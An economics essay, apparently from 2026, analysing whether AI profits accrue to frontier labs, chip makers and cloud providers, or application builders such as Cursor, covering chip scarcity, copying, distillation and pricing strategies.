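A lead over copiers isn't enough to make the leading labs profitable, because they also compete with each other. Suppose a lab earns $1 billion a month above its running costs for as long as its best model stays ahead of every copy. Copies arrive after four months, and each new model costs $3 billion. A lab that releases a model every four months takes in $12 billion a year, spends $9 billion on new models and keeps $3 billion. If it releases one every two months, it still takes in $12 billion but spends $18 billion, so it loses $6 billion. It would do this only because another leading lab would otherwise take its customers. Many releases are probably updates that cost far less than a full training run, so actual spending is lower, but a short release cycle is still a sign of competition among the leading labs as well as of their lead over copiers.

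Bertrand's argument also applies to competition between leading labs. If two of them have equally good models and enough chips to serve everyone, they will undercut each other until prices fall to cost, even if every copier is years behind. Staying ahead of copiers is profitable only if the leaders' models differ in ways buyers care about, or if chips are scarce.

The leaders would also do better if they all spent less on training. *Underinvestment and Market Structure*, a theoretical study, found that firms can hold back from investing when each fears setting off a spending war, even though any one of them could gain a lasting lead by investing. This restraint breaks down when patents are weak and rivals can easily use one another's discoveries. AI labs hire each other's researchers and quickly adopt each other's methods, so they probably couldn't quietly agree to slow down.

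Dwarkesh Patel raised a different objection with Amodei, that a lab can never stop improving its model if it earns money only because that model is better than the alternatives. Amodei disagreed, saying that training budgets would level off while algorithms kept improving, and that the cost of entry would keep the number of firms small. But the cost of reaching a given standard falls over time. At the rate Goldstein and Salib use, it halves every eight months, so an entry cost of $500 million falls to $100 million in about 19 months. If the leading models didn't improve for that long, the market in the example would grow from three firms to nine. To keep out newcomers, the leaders have to keep improving their models and prevent the improvements from leaking. Patel doubted that they could prevent leaks, since few technologies spread as quickly as new AI algorithms.

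Amodei did accept that profits could fall in one other way. If AI systems learn to build AI systems, anyone might be able to produce a good model. He expected this to remove the advantages of companies in every industry at about the same time.

### When chips run short

A shortage of computing power can keep prices up even when no lab has a better model or holds back from competing on price. Suppose the two identical labs from the earlier example, which can each review a contract at a cost of $3, have chips for only 300 million reviews each, while buyers want a billion at $6. Neither lab gains by cutting its price, because it can't serve the customers it would win. The price rises until buyers want only 600 million reviews, and both labs earn a good margin on every one.

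Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, has pressed this case harder than any other industry analyst. In the 2026 interview *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, he said that renting chips that draw a megawatt of electricity costs roughly $10–15 million a year. Anthropic's revenue had reached as much as $50 million per megawatt. OpenAI, by contrast, had once lost money on every answer from GPT-4.

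The shortage explains only part of that difference. According to Dylan Patel, anyone can rent the same chips, download the open-weight model Kimi and earn more than the rent, so the shortage helps every seller of tokens. Anthropic earns much more per megawatt than such a host because customers will pay more for tokens from a better model. That quality lead is worth more when chips are scarce, because a lab with a better model can outbid everyone else for the chips.

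Dylan Patel expects this to be self-reinforcing. OpenAI and Anthropic began 2026 with about two gigawatts each and were due to end it with more than five. They took about 30% of the computing power that came online that year, and Patel expected them to take 40–50% in 2027. If they end up with most of the world's chips, open-weight models will do less to hold down the two companies' prices, because others will have fewer chips to run those models on.

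A weakness in this argument is that chip owners can see what the labs earn and raise the rent. SpaceX has already charged $25–40 million per megawatt, and Dwarkesh Patel thinks the price of chips should eventually rise close to whatever the labs can make from them. The shortage might then enrich the suppliers.

The other is that a great deal of computing power has not yet produced a long lead. Dylan Patel estimated that most leading Chinese labs had 100–200 megawatts, a small fraction of Anthropic's total, but judged that their models were not far behind in quality. The main training run for Anthropic's Mythos used less than 200 megawatts for about two months, which would cost at most $500 million at the rents above. Labs use most of their computing power for experiments and serving customers. A shortage of chips limits how many people a smaller lab can serve much more than it limits how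 good its model can be.

Narayanan and Kapur expect the shortage to pass as new data centres add capacity and better algorithms get more tokens out of every chip. Prices would then fall towards marginal cost, and the healthy margins of 2026 would be temporary.

Dylan Patel also expects supply to grow quickly, with 30 gigawatts added in 2026, 50 in 2027 and about 70 in 2028. The newest chips do several times as much work per watt as the previous generation. But the makers of the machines that print advanced chips depend on suppliers who are slow to expand. Carl Zeiss, which makes the mirrors for those machines, was planning for about 100 machines a year by the end of the decade, fewer than Patel thought the profits would justify. A shortage that lasts until 2030 would be temporary, but it would outlast many generations of models.

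The labs' profitable business might also be smaller than their investors are paying for. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026), a scenario analysis, compares frontier models to luxury cars. In its scenario, closed models stay technically superior and profitable, but only for the minority of work that needs them, such as new science or high-stakes regulated tasks. Open models, which cost about a thousandth as much to develop, do the routine coding and drafting. The study adds that if investors are financing data centres as though the luxury market were as large as the mass market, either their assumptions or that market structure will have to change. The comparison depends on the top of the market's share of spending rather than its share of volume. On OpenRouter in October, closed models supplied about three in ten paid tokens but received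 72% of the spending.

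## The case that chip makers and cloud companies take the profit

A copied model needs chips just as the original does, and people use a model more when it is cheap. Copying that hurts a lab may therefore help the companies that make chips or rent them out, which gives chip makers good reason to want free models to spread. Nvidia has agreed to buy Hugging Face, the site where developers download open-weight models, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's latest results filing.

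### Six assets, two years on

In 2024, when GPT-4 was still one of the best models on sale, Azoulay and colleagues doubted that patents could keep rivals from copying a lab's models. Google's researchers had published the transformer, the design behind modern language models, and much of the field's work is too abstract to patent. Secrecy works better for a while, because a lab can hide its weights and training data, and much of the skill of training a model is learned on the job. But engineers change employers, and weights leak. By the end of 2023, 30% of the language models from startups and academic groups descended from Meta's leaked LLaMA.

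Azoulay and colleagues expected control of complementary assets to last longer. Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk still dominate synthetic insulin more than twenty years after the patents on its formulation expired, because they have the brands and distribution. The table lists the six assets the paper named for language models, with a judgment on how scarce each one is now.

| Asset | What it does for a lab | Scarce in late 2026? |
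|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Trains the model | Yes, chip makers can't meet demand |
| Capacity to serve users | Answers requests quickly and reliably | Yes, since it needs the same chips |
| Safety and governance | Satisfies regulators and cautious customers | Only where rules are strict |
| Benchmarks | Measure progress and prove it to buyers | No, hundreds are public |
| Non-public training data | Teaches the model what rivals' models lack | Less than in 2024, since rivals can train on a stronger model's answers |
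| Feedback from users | Improves the model as people use it | Unproven, and business contracts usually forbid it |

That leaves access to advanced chips as the clearest bottleneck. Azoulay and colleagues expected large technology companies, not chip makers in particular, to control the key assets and confine newcomers to building applications, as happened with smartphones. OpenAI and Anthropic have since stayed at the frontier, so the forecast about newcomers looks wrong. But both did so on rented machines, and both sold stakes to the cloud companies they rented from.

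### Between the chip makers and the customers

Garicano and Saa-Requejo describe the labs as caught between customers who can leave at once and suppliers who are each monopolists in their own layer. That is nearly true of TSMC, but three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) dominate memory chips. Garicano and Saa-Requejo cite a SemiAnalysis report on N3, the TSMC process used to make many of the newest AI chips. AI chips used 9% of N3's output in 2025, and SemiAnalysis projected 60% for 2026 and 90% for 2027. Nvidia and the cloud companies hold multi-year contracts for that output, so a newcomer can't secure supply simply by offering to pay more. Once AI takes 90%, there will also be few other chips left to displace, so further growth will have to come from new plants.

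The suppliers' accounts fit this description. The table compares the latest quarters of Nvidia, TSMC and Anthropic, using the adjusted operating margin for Anthropic given earlier.

| Company | Revenue | Gross margin | Operating margin | Operating profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $115.8 billion | 74.8% | 67% | $77.5 billion |
| TSMC | $46.7 billion | 66.4% | 58.7% | $27 billion |
| Anthropic | $16.8 billion | Not known | 11% | $1.8 billion |

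Nvidia earned about 42 times as much as Anthropic from operations, on about seven times the revenue. Nvidia's revenue had doubled in a year while its gross margin rose from 73.4%, so customers had not bargained the price down even though they were buying far more. The TSMC figures come from *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*, a Chinese news report by 郑 (2026). Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026) attributes a small fall in TSMC's gross margin to growing shipments from its new 2-nanometre process, since a new process earns less at first.

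The suppliers also take profit from one another. Nvidia expects a gross margin of 71–72% on revenue of about $130 billion in the current quarter, according to secwatch.observer. That is about $4 billion less gross profit than a 74.8% margin would produce, and memory makers probably receive much of the difference. In August Nvidia told customers that it would charge over 15% more for some systems shipped from early 2027, according to Fortune's *Nvidia customers notified about AI-related price hikes above 15%* (2026). *Nvidia says it's raising some prices more than 15%* (Morganbesser, 2026) attributes the increase to soaring memory costs.

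A company's profit can rise even when its margin falls. Suppose a system sells for $100 and costs Nvidia $25, a margin of 75%. If more expensive memory adds $8 to the cost and Nvidia raises the price by 15%, its profit on the system rises from $75 to $82, although its margin falls to 71%. The customer's extra $15 covers the whole increase in memory cost and adds $7 to Nvidia's profit.

The case for the cloud companies is harder to prove, because they are also Nvidia's customers. The largest of them bought $60.1 billion of its products in the quarter, more than half of its data-centre sales. In 2024 Azoulay and colleagues used Meta's plan to own 350,000 Nvidia chips, worth about $10 billion, to show how expensive it had become to compete. For 2026, analysts expected the four biggest cloud and internet companies to make $665 billion in capital investments, according to Garicano and Saa-Requejo.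 Writing that off over six years would add about $111 billion to the companies' yearly costs, before electricity and staff. Nvidia books its profit when it delivers a chip, but the cloud company must rent that chip out for years at a good price to earn a profit.

### Why Nvidia and TSMC don't charge more

Nvidia and TSMC mostly ration scarce chips instead of raising prices until only the highest bidders are left. They decide how many chips each buyer gets, at contract prices far below what some buyers would pay. Garicano and Saa-Requejo call this a puzzle. Their answer is that the suppliers want as many people as possible to use AI, and expect to collect more revenue later from a larger market.

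Rationing also changes who profits. Suppose a chip costs Nvidia $10,000, the contract price is $40,000 and the chip is worth $60,000 to a cloud company. Nvidia earns $30,000, and the cloud company gets a chip worth $20,000 more than it paid. If the cloud company has already promised a lab low rent for several years, much of that $20,000 passes to the lab. Garicano and Saa-Requejo think TSMC, Nvidia and the memory makers capture the gains from scarcity. But the further the contract price is below the chip's value, the more of those gains must go to whoever signed a contract early.

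High prices would also encourage customers to find other suppliers, which may be a simpler reason for restraint. Tesla and SpaceX have started a chip-making project called Terafab. According to 张's *台积电法说会*, TSMC is discussing a partnership with the project but insists on running any plant itself, and its chief executive, C. C. Wei, said the company had no intention of leaving business for others. That remark fits both this reason and Garicano and Saa-Requejo's explanation.

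Nvidia still seems to be rationing chips despite raising its price by 15%. The increase followed a rise in costs and was much smaller than the one needed to eliminate the queue.

### Rent, stakes and resale

A cloud company can profit from a lab in several ways at once, as Microsoft's deal with OpenAI shows. *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem* (Barnett, 2026) describes the terms as they stood at the end of 2025. Microsoft committed about $13 billion, starting with $1 billion in 2019, and OpenAI agreed to use Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft was to receive a 20% cut through 2030, up to a cap. It could also put OpenAI's models into its own products, such as the Copilot assistant in Office, and offer them to its cloud customers.

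In the contract-review example, the lab had $3 left from each $6 review to put towards training. If the cloud company also took 20% of the lab's revenue, it would collect $1.20 on top of its rent, and the lab would have $1.80 left. The lab would have to sell 2.2 billion reviews instead of 1.33 billion to break even. If the law firm also bought its contract checker from the cloud company, the cloud company would receive the application builder's $10 as well.

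Cloud companies get back some of the money they invest in labs as server rent. When a cloud company puts $1 billion into a lab and the lab spends it on the investor's servers, the cloud company books $1 billion of sales and still holds its stake. The stake is also a hedge. It gains value if the labs become very profitable, and if cheap copies take the market instead, somebody still has to rent servers to run them. But if the lab failed, the cloud company would lose both its investment and a large customer.

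### Foreclosure or a division of labour

Competition authorities in the United States, the European Union and Britain have investigated these ties. They worry that a company with a strong position in cloud computing or office software could use that position to control the market for models too. Barnett, a law professor at the University of Southern California, thinks the evidence so far doesn't support this concern.

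He starts from an old objection by economists and lawyers associated with the University of Chicago. Suppose one company sold all the world's computing power, a finished AI task sold for $6, and labs needed $2 per task to cover their other costs. The company could already charge labs $4 per task for computing. If it bought a lab, it would receive the full $6 but pay the $2 itself, so it would still make $4 before the cost of supplying the computing. It would therefore gain nothing by driving labs out of business. If it bought one anyway, the likelier reason would be that the two work more efficiently together.

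Barnett accepts that the objection has exceptions. The main one is foreclosure, in which a company cuts rivals off from something they need, such as a key input or a route to customers. In the 1990s Netscape made the leading web browser, and Microsoft saw it as a threat to the dominance of Windows. Microsoft gave its own browser away with Windows and used near-exclusive deals to keep Netscape out of the main distribution channels. Netscape eventually sold itself to AOL. Microsoft gave up browser revenue to protect a more valuable business, a motive the $6 example leaves out. Barnett adds that foreclosure harms competition only if the excluded company is at least as efficient as the one excluding it.

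For AI, he sees a division of labour instead. The cloud companies have money and machines, and the labs are better at inventing models. Labs usually work with several cloud companies, so no single one can cut them off. He also points out that ChatGPT, which Microsoft's money helped create, had about 75% of the American market for chatbots that answer questions. He adds that some commentators now regard such services as a threat to Google's search engine.

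Josef Drexl and Daria Kim accept that alliances between large technology companies and smaller AI developers promise efficiency, but argue that they put competition in innovation at risk, according to the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition's *The Dilemma of AI Alliances* (2025). A paper described by Oxford Law Blogs (2026) proposes that competition law protect developers from undue restrictions in such agreements and leave them free to choose how they license their models. Madhavi Singh of Yale Law School argues that companies that ought to compete are instead cooperating in Stargate, a data-centre venture that involves OpenAI, Oracle and Nvidia, and that the venture could stifle competition (Fortune, 2025).

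Barnett's strongest point, that labs can use several suppliers, depends on those suppliers having chips to spare. During a shortage, a lab that loses its place with one cloud company may find that the others have already promised their chips to someone else. A cloud company that also sells its own models could then hold a rival back by putting it at the end of the queue, without any exclusive contract. But a cloud company that owns part of the rival would damage its own investment by doing so.

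The two readings also imply different profits. If cloud companies compete to fund the labs, they should earn roughly the return investors normally expect for that much risk. If they can shut labs out, they can keep demanding a higher return.

### Ways out for the labs

Labs have been reducing their dependence on Nvidia. Anthropic runs Claude on chips designed by Google and Amazon as well as on Nvidia's, and OpenAI has been designing a chip with Broadcom. Nvidia's biggest customers are also designing their own chips, which gives them bargaining power. But TSMC manufactures most of these alternatives as well as Nvidia's chips, so a lab that moves from Nvidia's chips to Google's weakens Nvidia's position without changing TSMC's.

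New factories could do more to lower prices. TSMC usually builds four or five at a time and now has about 20 under way. It plans capital spending of $60–64 billion in 2026, and more in later years. But its second Arizona plant won't start mass production until the third quarter of 2027, and a newly announced N3 plant in Tainan won't until the first half of 2028. Wei said the gap between supply and demand was still large and that he couldn't tell whether it would widen or narrow, because customers kept raising their orders.

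If demand falls short, some suppliers will suffer more than others. Nvidia has promised to buy $390 billion of supplies, up from $279 billion. The new figure is about 13 times the cost of everything it sold in the latest quarter. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) puts the company's total commitments to suppliers and customers at $540 billion. The supply contracts give Nvidia a claim on parts during a shortage, but in a glut it would have to pay for parts that it couldn't sell at today's prices.

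A glut would probably hurt cloud companies sooner, because they own the machines and their rents would drop as soon as contracts ran out. Those that rent out little besides AI chips have the least to fall back on. In October 2026, amid worries about whether AI spending would pay off, the shares and bonds of CoreWeave, one such company, fell sharply in the same week that TSMC reported a record profit, according to 张, in *台积电Q3净利润7631亿元新台币超预期，同比激增68.7%，毛利率小幅承压*.

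## The case that the profit lies in applications

Cheap models help anyone who builds with them. A company that sells a contract checker or a coding tool can buy tokens from whichever lab offers the best deal while keeping its own customers. Garicano and Saa-Requejo therefore expect much of the profit to go to the organisations that use models. Narayanan and Kapur also think the profit lies in applications, but they expect the labs to pursue it by building applications themselves.

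### What a tax office lacks

Garicano and Saa-Requejo argue that in most uses a better model adds only a little value. AI makes it cheaper to process information, but that cost rarely holds organisations back. More often they lack a new way of doing the work, the authority to impose one, data that nobody else has, or the political skill to deal with people who resist. Garicano develops the argument in *Messy Jobs*, his book with Jin Li and Yanhui Wu.

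One of their examples is a tax authority that wants to use AI to find fraud. Existing models can already do much of the work of going through old files, comparing declarations and picking out anomalies. But the authority must give a legal justification for every decision against a taxpayer, who can appeal.

Suppose a fraud authority's lawyers can defend 1,000 decisions a year. If 80% of the cases a model flags are really fraud, the authority catches 800 cheats. A better model that is right 88% of the time raises that to 880. If the authority instead reorganises its legal work so that the same lawyers can handle 2,000 cases, it catches 1,600 with the old model. If the new model can also draft the justifications and prepare the appeals, upgrading would raise the 1,000-case limit too, though somebody would still have to allow the lawyers to rely on those drafts.

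Their other example is American hospitals. From 2009 the US government spent $27 billion under the HITECH Act to move patients' records onto computers. More than a decade later, doctors spent about half their day filling in those records and about a quarter with patients. The hospitals had the technology but hadn't learned how to use it well.

Some evidence from 2026 fits this account. Garicano and Saa-Requejo cite the Stanford AI Index, which found that agents accounted for a single-digit percentage of activity in nearly all business functions. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reports that 40% of nearly 1,000 companies surveyed by the consulting firm Bain said AI had cut their costs by less than 10%. Bain concluded that "the value didn't arrive". But many of the other 60% may have saved more, and Bain may have an interest in this conclusion because it sells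 advice on how to reorganise companies.

### Who gets paid for the reorganising

If the ability to reorganise work is scarce, the organisation that has it should get most of the benefit. In the contract example, that organisation is the law firm, which keeps $90 of the $100, while the application builder keeps $1. To earn more, the builder has to do some of the reorganising that the firm can't do alone, or own something its rivals lack. Garicano and Saa-Requejo's "implementation layer" includes both the users of AI and the companies that sell it to them, but their examples are all users. Nobody in the hospital example had removed the bottleneck, so it can't show who profits from removing it.

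They add that organisations can do well out of AI without owning a model only as long as models stay cheap and plentiful. They want Europe and other middle powers to pay jointly for an open-weight model one or two steps behind the frontier, partly to guard against one supplier locking in the market.

The builder's advantage is that it can change models quickly. The newsletter writer Michael Parekh (2026), in *Anthropic's Margin, OpenAI's Opportunity*, calls such companies wholesale buyers that earn the difference between what their users pay and what they pay the labs. Citing The Information, Parekh reports that Replit, an AI coding app, moved most of its model spending from Anthropic to OpenAI in return for a discount of more than 30%. The contract is worth over $100 million a year, and the code changes took hours.

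The contract checker spends $6 of every $10 it takes in on tokens, so a 30% discount would save it $1.80 per review and raise its profit from $1 to $2.80. But if its competitors got the same discount, they could cut their prices, and most of the saving would go to the law firms. A builder that can easily switch models therefore still needs to give its own customers a reason to stay.

### Cursor and its supplier

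Four MIT classmates founded Anysphere and launched its coding tool, Cursor, in March 2023. They wanted to make a better version of VS Code, Microsoft's open-source code editor. Cursor relied heavily on Anthropic's models, and one employee who knew the figures said that its API use had once brought in about 40–50% of Anthropic's revenue. 鲍 reports this in *“AI编程新贵”Cursor来时路*, a Chinese-language history of the company based on press reports.

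Anthropic then built its own coding agent, Claude Code. Before the release, its executives privately assured Cursor's leaders that Claude Code was more a research project than a major commercial product. By February 2026, Claude Code had annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) of $2.5 billion, about $500 million more than Cursor's. Developers posted on social media that they were cancelling Cursor and moving to Claude Code. Anthropic had also cut off another coding start-up, Windsurf, from its models during takeover talks, so Cursor's leaders had reason to worry about losing access.

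On 5 January 2026 Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, called an urgent company-wide meeting and said that Cursor had to build its own models. The company developed its Composer models from Moonshot's open-weight Kimi, and says it did more than 85% of the work on Composer 2.5.

Cursor didn't have the chips it needed to train models. In April it agreed to a deal that let Elon Musk's SpaceX, which had absorbed his AI lab xAI, buy it for $60 billion. If the purchase fell through, SpaceX would pay Cursor $1.5 billion and provide $8.5 billion of free computing. The companies signed a binding all-stock agreement in June, as Dina (2026) reported in *SpaceX makes its $60bn Cursor takeover official*. When the purchase closed in August, Cursor (2026) told customers that SpaceX's chips would let it offer stronger models at lower cost.

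The sale led another supplier to drop Cursor. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* announced that the lab would stop supplying Cursor, with a proposed end date of 12 November. OpenAI's contract gave it a limited time to cancel after Cursor changed owners. OpenAI said it was cancelling because it couldn't trust SpaceX to follow its terms. It pointed out that Twitter had broken a contract after Musk bought it, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service. OpenAI also had a commercial motive, since Cursor now belonged to a rival lab.

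Cursor's owners did very well from its sale to SpaceX. Investors had valued the company at less than $3 billion at the start of 2025. Sacra's *Why SpaceX bought Cursor* puts its annualised revenue at about $4 billion, roughly twice the February figure, so competition from Claude Code hadn't stopped its growth. But Sacra also estimates its gross margin at about −20%. At that rate, Cursor would spend $4.8 billion a year to serve customers who paid it $4 billion, before research costs. SpaceX got a large business customer base and extensive data on how programmers work. Musk has said that recent versions of SpaceX's model, Grok, improved significantly after training on Cursor data. Cursor's hold on its customers and data was therefore worth a lot to a lab, but Cursor hadn't made a gross profit from it on its own.

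### Why a builder can lose money where a lab would not

According to an earlier report by Newcomer, a newsletter about start-ups, Cursor's losses came from some individual developers on subscriptions, who used enormous amounts of model time that Cursor had to pay Anthropic for. Business customers were far more profitable because they paid partly according to use.

A lab selling the same subscription has lower costs. Parekh reports that Anthropic has told partners its gross margin on existing models is around 75%, so $100 of tokens would cost it about $25 to supply. Suppose a developer pays $200 a month and uses tokens that cost Cursor $240. Cursor loses $40, a margin of −20%. If Anthropic sold the developer the same subscription, the tokens would cost it about $60, leaving about $140. It could halve the price and still make about $40.

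This advantage shrinks when chips are scarce. If another customer would have paid $240 for those tokens through the API, Anthropic gives up $240 of revenue to earn $200. It might still do so to win the developer, but the subscription would no longer be cheap to offer.

After Cursor raised its prices, some companies moved to Claude Code, according to *Cursor price hikes push enterprises to Claude Code, and beyond* (Constantin, 2026). Others dropped both products for open-source harnesses, the software that gives a model tools, files and instructions, and cut their coding bills by up to 97%. This is evidence against the view that applications are safe from copying. If a free harness works well enough, application builders face the same kind of competition that labs face from open-weight models.

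Builders can also replace the labs' models with their own. Cognition, another coding company, is working on alternatives to Claude to cut its bills, as are Meta and Microsoft. A builder with its own model pays for chips instead of tokens and avoids the lab's margin. If it could match Anthropic's efficiency, the $240 of tokens in the example would cost it $60. Few builders can come close to that efficiency, and those that adapt an open-weight model depend on others continuing to publish good ones. Cursor dealt with this by joining a company that has its own chips and lab.

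Coding may be an unusually hard market for independent builders because the labs' own products have grown fastest there. Garicano and Saa-Requejo point out that coding is only a small part of the economy. A company that sells to tax offices or machine-tool makers works with customers whose records the labs can't easily get. Those customers also change slowly, so the builder may face less competition but take years to grow.

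### What each layer lets a lab charge for

Narayanan and Kapur think Garicano and Saa-Requejo are wrong to treat the labs only as sellers of models. When computer hardware became a commodity, IBM became a services company and eventually sold its PC business to Lenovo. Telecoms companies tried to avoid becoming "dumb pipes" and failed. Narayanan and Kapur believe the labs can also choose to try to move beyond selling models.

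They describe a stack of things a customer might pay for. A lab can bill by the token at any level, but the levels differ in how easily the customer could get the same thing from somebody else.

Bertrand's argument covers raw inference, which is the bottom layer. Products such as ChatGPT and Claude Code are one layer up. A lawyer who subscribes to ChatGPT gets a model along with an interface, past conversations and a familiar way of working, so a rival with an equally good model isn't selling quite the same thing. ChatGPT has long brought in most of OpenAI's revenue. Anthropic still earned most of its revenue from its API in early 2026, but Narayanan and Kapur thought the growth of Claude Code might soon change that.

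A lab can also change the model to suit the product. *拆解Anthropic*, by 深流研究所 (2026), gives an example from 2023, when users complained that Claude 2 didn't follow instructions. Anthropic's staff read the failed sessions that users had agreed to share and traced about 80% of these early complaints to a single fault: the model couldn't reliably write JSON, a strict format that programs use to exchange data. One missing bracket makes the receiving program reject the message, which can stop an agent at its first step. A lab can train the next model to fix such a fault, while a builder can only write software to work around it, and that software may get in the way once a better model arrives.

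The next layer is business software with AI at its centre. A law firm might have a system set up with its past contracts, client information and rules, which it would have to add again if it switched to a competitor. OpenAI has made a start with ChatGPT's company knowledge feature, and Anthropic wants its agents to work inside systems of record, the databases where companies keep their official information. Narayanan and Kapur think the labs are most vulnerable here, because companies such as Salesforce, Workday and SAP already hold the data and Microsoft has long relationships with the customers.

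Labs also sell custom deployment, either by sending their own engineers to work inside a customer's business or by forming partnerships with consulting firms such as PwC. The customer is paying for the reorganisation that Garicano and Saa-Requejo consider the scarce part, and each job is different, so there is no standard price. But the lab has to pay for engineers' time on every job, which makes this more like consulting than selling software. Narayanan and Kapur don't place it neatly in the stack because it earns money from the transition to AI, and much of that work will end once workplaces have changed.

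"Digital workers", agents that companies treat as members of staff, are at the top. Anthropic's Claude Tag, launched in June 2026, may be the first such release from a major AI company. A digital worker on every team would pick up knowledge that nobody has written down, and the seller could compare its price with a salary instead of a software licence. Suppose an agent does a fifth of the work of a lawyer who costs $150,000 a year. The firm might pay up to $30,000 for it, even if its tokens cost only $2,000. But if another lab offers an equivalent agent for $5,000, the first lab can charge more than that only if its agent has information about the firm that the new one lacks. Narayanan and Kapur say that such an agent would be like an employee the firm can't fire, and they expect companies to resist for that reason.

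So far, selling applications has not protected the labs from price cuts. Parekh describes an American bank that had begun moving some work to Claude. OpenAI let it double its ChatGPT seats to 500 for the same total of about $40,000 a year, or less than $7 a seat per month, when the usual price is over $20. Application companies are also starting to compete with the labs' own products. According to Constantin's *Cursor Sand* (2026), Cursor has been developing a general office agent to compete with Claude Cowork and ChatGPT Work. A product alone is therefore weak protection, at least until the industry matures.

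Anthropic's prospectus puts more weight on using its AI to help build better AI. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads this "closing the loop" as the company's core business plan and says that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. Narayanan and Kapur consider it highly implausible that self-improvement will give one lab a runaway lead, which is why they look to applications.

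### Charging for results

The most ambitious way to charge for an application is by outcome, for example with a percentage of the costs it saves or a fee for each customer complaint it resolves. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, has said that revenue should "scale with the value of intelligence". In the contract example, a lab that took 20% of the value of each review would receive $20 instead of $6.

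But the lab would first have to know that the review was worth $100. That depends on what the law firm would have done without the model. The firm knows this and the lab doesn't, and the firm has a strong incentive to understate the value. Narayanan and Kapur add that both sides can cheat on simpler measures. If a company pays for each resolved support ticket, it can pack several problems into one ticket, and the seller can close tickets without fixing anything. Outcomes also vary by industry and firm, and the labs lack the customer teams that business software companies spent decades building.

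Competition also makes outcome pricing difficult. Suppose one law firm values a review at $100 and another at $20, while rivals charge a flat $10 per review. A lab charging 20% of the value would ask the first firm for $20 and the second for $4. The first would go to a rival, and the second would stay, leaving the lab $1 after the $3 cost of running the model. A lab that charges by outcome while others charge by the token can therefore end up with the least valuable customers. Narayanan and Kapur accordingly think outcome pricing is unlikely in the short term, and see it as a way for labs to collect more from customers who are already locked in.

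### AI inside software the customer already has

Microsoft puts its Copilot assistant into Microsoft 365, and Google puts Gemini into Workspace. Customers already pay for the office software, so the AI seems to cost them nothing extra. Microsoft and Google can add it when a contract comes up for renewal, while OpenAI and Anthropic have to persuade the customer to approve a new expense.

Bundling limits the price of a separate product just as a weaker rival limits the price of a better model. Suppose a lab's assistant is worth $30 a month to an office worker, and the one bundled with the office software is worth $18. Because the worker already has the bundled assistant, the lab can charge no more than the $12 difference. If its assistant costs $10 a month to run, the lab earns at most $2 a month from that worker, even though its product is better.

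Microsoft and Google have to pay for inference too, so a popular free assistant could become expensive. Either company might respond by limiting use or supplying a cheaper model, which would leave more room for a separate product. Microsoft's efforts to reduce its Claude bill suggest that these costs matter. Owning VS Code also did not keep programmers from moving to Cursor and Claude Code. Bundling probably works best for ordinary office tasks, where employees may not notice the difference between a good model and a slightly better one.

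### Whether labs will keep selling to builders

In Narayanan and Kapur's summary, Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, thinks that customers at the frontier of knowledge work will pay large premiums for the labs' own products, and everyone else will be satisfied with open models. He also predicts that the labs will let their API businesses decay to protect those products. A lab could do this gradually, by keeping its newest model for its own applications or by raising API prices.

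The contract example shows when this would be profitable. The lab earns $3 above its running costs on each review sold through the builder. If it sold its own contract checker for the same $10, with the same $3 for staff and sales, it would earn $4. But if it refuses to supply the builder, the builder can go to another lab and keep many of its customers, so the lab gains only if more than three-quarters of them move to its own product. That might happen if no other model were good enough, but it is unlikely while a builder can change supplier within hours, as Replit did.

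A chip shortage makes Lambert's prediction more plausible. If the lab can sell every token it produces through its own product, it earns $4 on each review instead of $3, and it doesn't need to worry about whether the builder switches to another supplier.

In autumn 2026 OpenAI was cutting API prices to win customers such as Replit, the opposite of what Lambert predicts. But it also offered DataCamp, a big Anthropic customer, 40% off its models if DataCamp used OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, instead of Claude Code. A lab can therefore use its API to sell its own application. The clearest cases of labs refusing to supply builders involve Windsurf and Cursor, but each refusal followed a sale of the company or talks about one, so these cases are better evidence of rivalry between labs than of a general retreat from API sales.

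## How quickly and cheaply a leading model can be copied

In the earlier example of three leading labs, each lost money if copies took four months to arrive and made a profit if they took eight. Most 2026 estimates put the delay between about four and eight months, so a lab's profits depend heavily on which estimate is right and on how much less the copier spends.

### How a lead leaks

Rivals learn a good deal from published research and from the engineers they hire, without copying any model. They can also save money by waiting. At the rate Goldstein and Salib give, the cost of reaching a given standard halves every eight months, so a company that waits two years pays an eighth of the original price.

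Knowing that something can be done is sometimes enough for a competitor to copy it. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before answering, but hid its full reasoning. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which worked in a similar way. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that R1 reached several of the same benchmark scores 4.3 months after o1-preview. DeepSeek let users read R1's reasoning and published its weights, which made further copying easier.

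A company that downloads an open-weight model skips most of the training but can't build the next model from the weights alone. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the full recipe for the training data. Anyone who wants a successor usually has to wait for the publisher to release one.

### What distillation saves

Distillation lets a rival buy part of a lab's work from the lab itself. A model learns to debug programs, for example, by training on many worked solutions. A lab can pay experts to write them, or it can have its own model attempt thousands of problems and keep the attempts that pass a test. The second method uses a lot of chip time because most attempts at a hard problem fail. A distiller instead sends the problems to a stronger model and pays only for the tokens.

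In February 2026 Anthropic accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and a third Chinese lab, MiniMax, of doing this on an industrial scale. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) reports that Anthropic counted some 16 million exchanges with Claude through more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If each exchange had 2,000 tokens of input and 2,000 of output, they would cost about $1 million in total at Claude Opus 4.8's prices of $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. If the exchanges were ten times as long, they would cost about $10 million.

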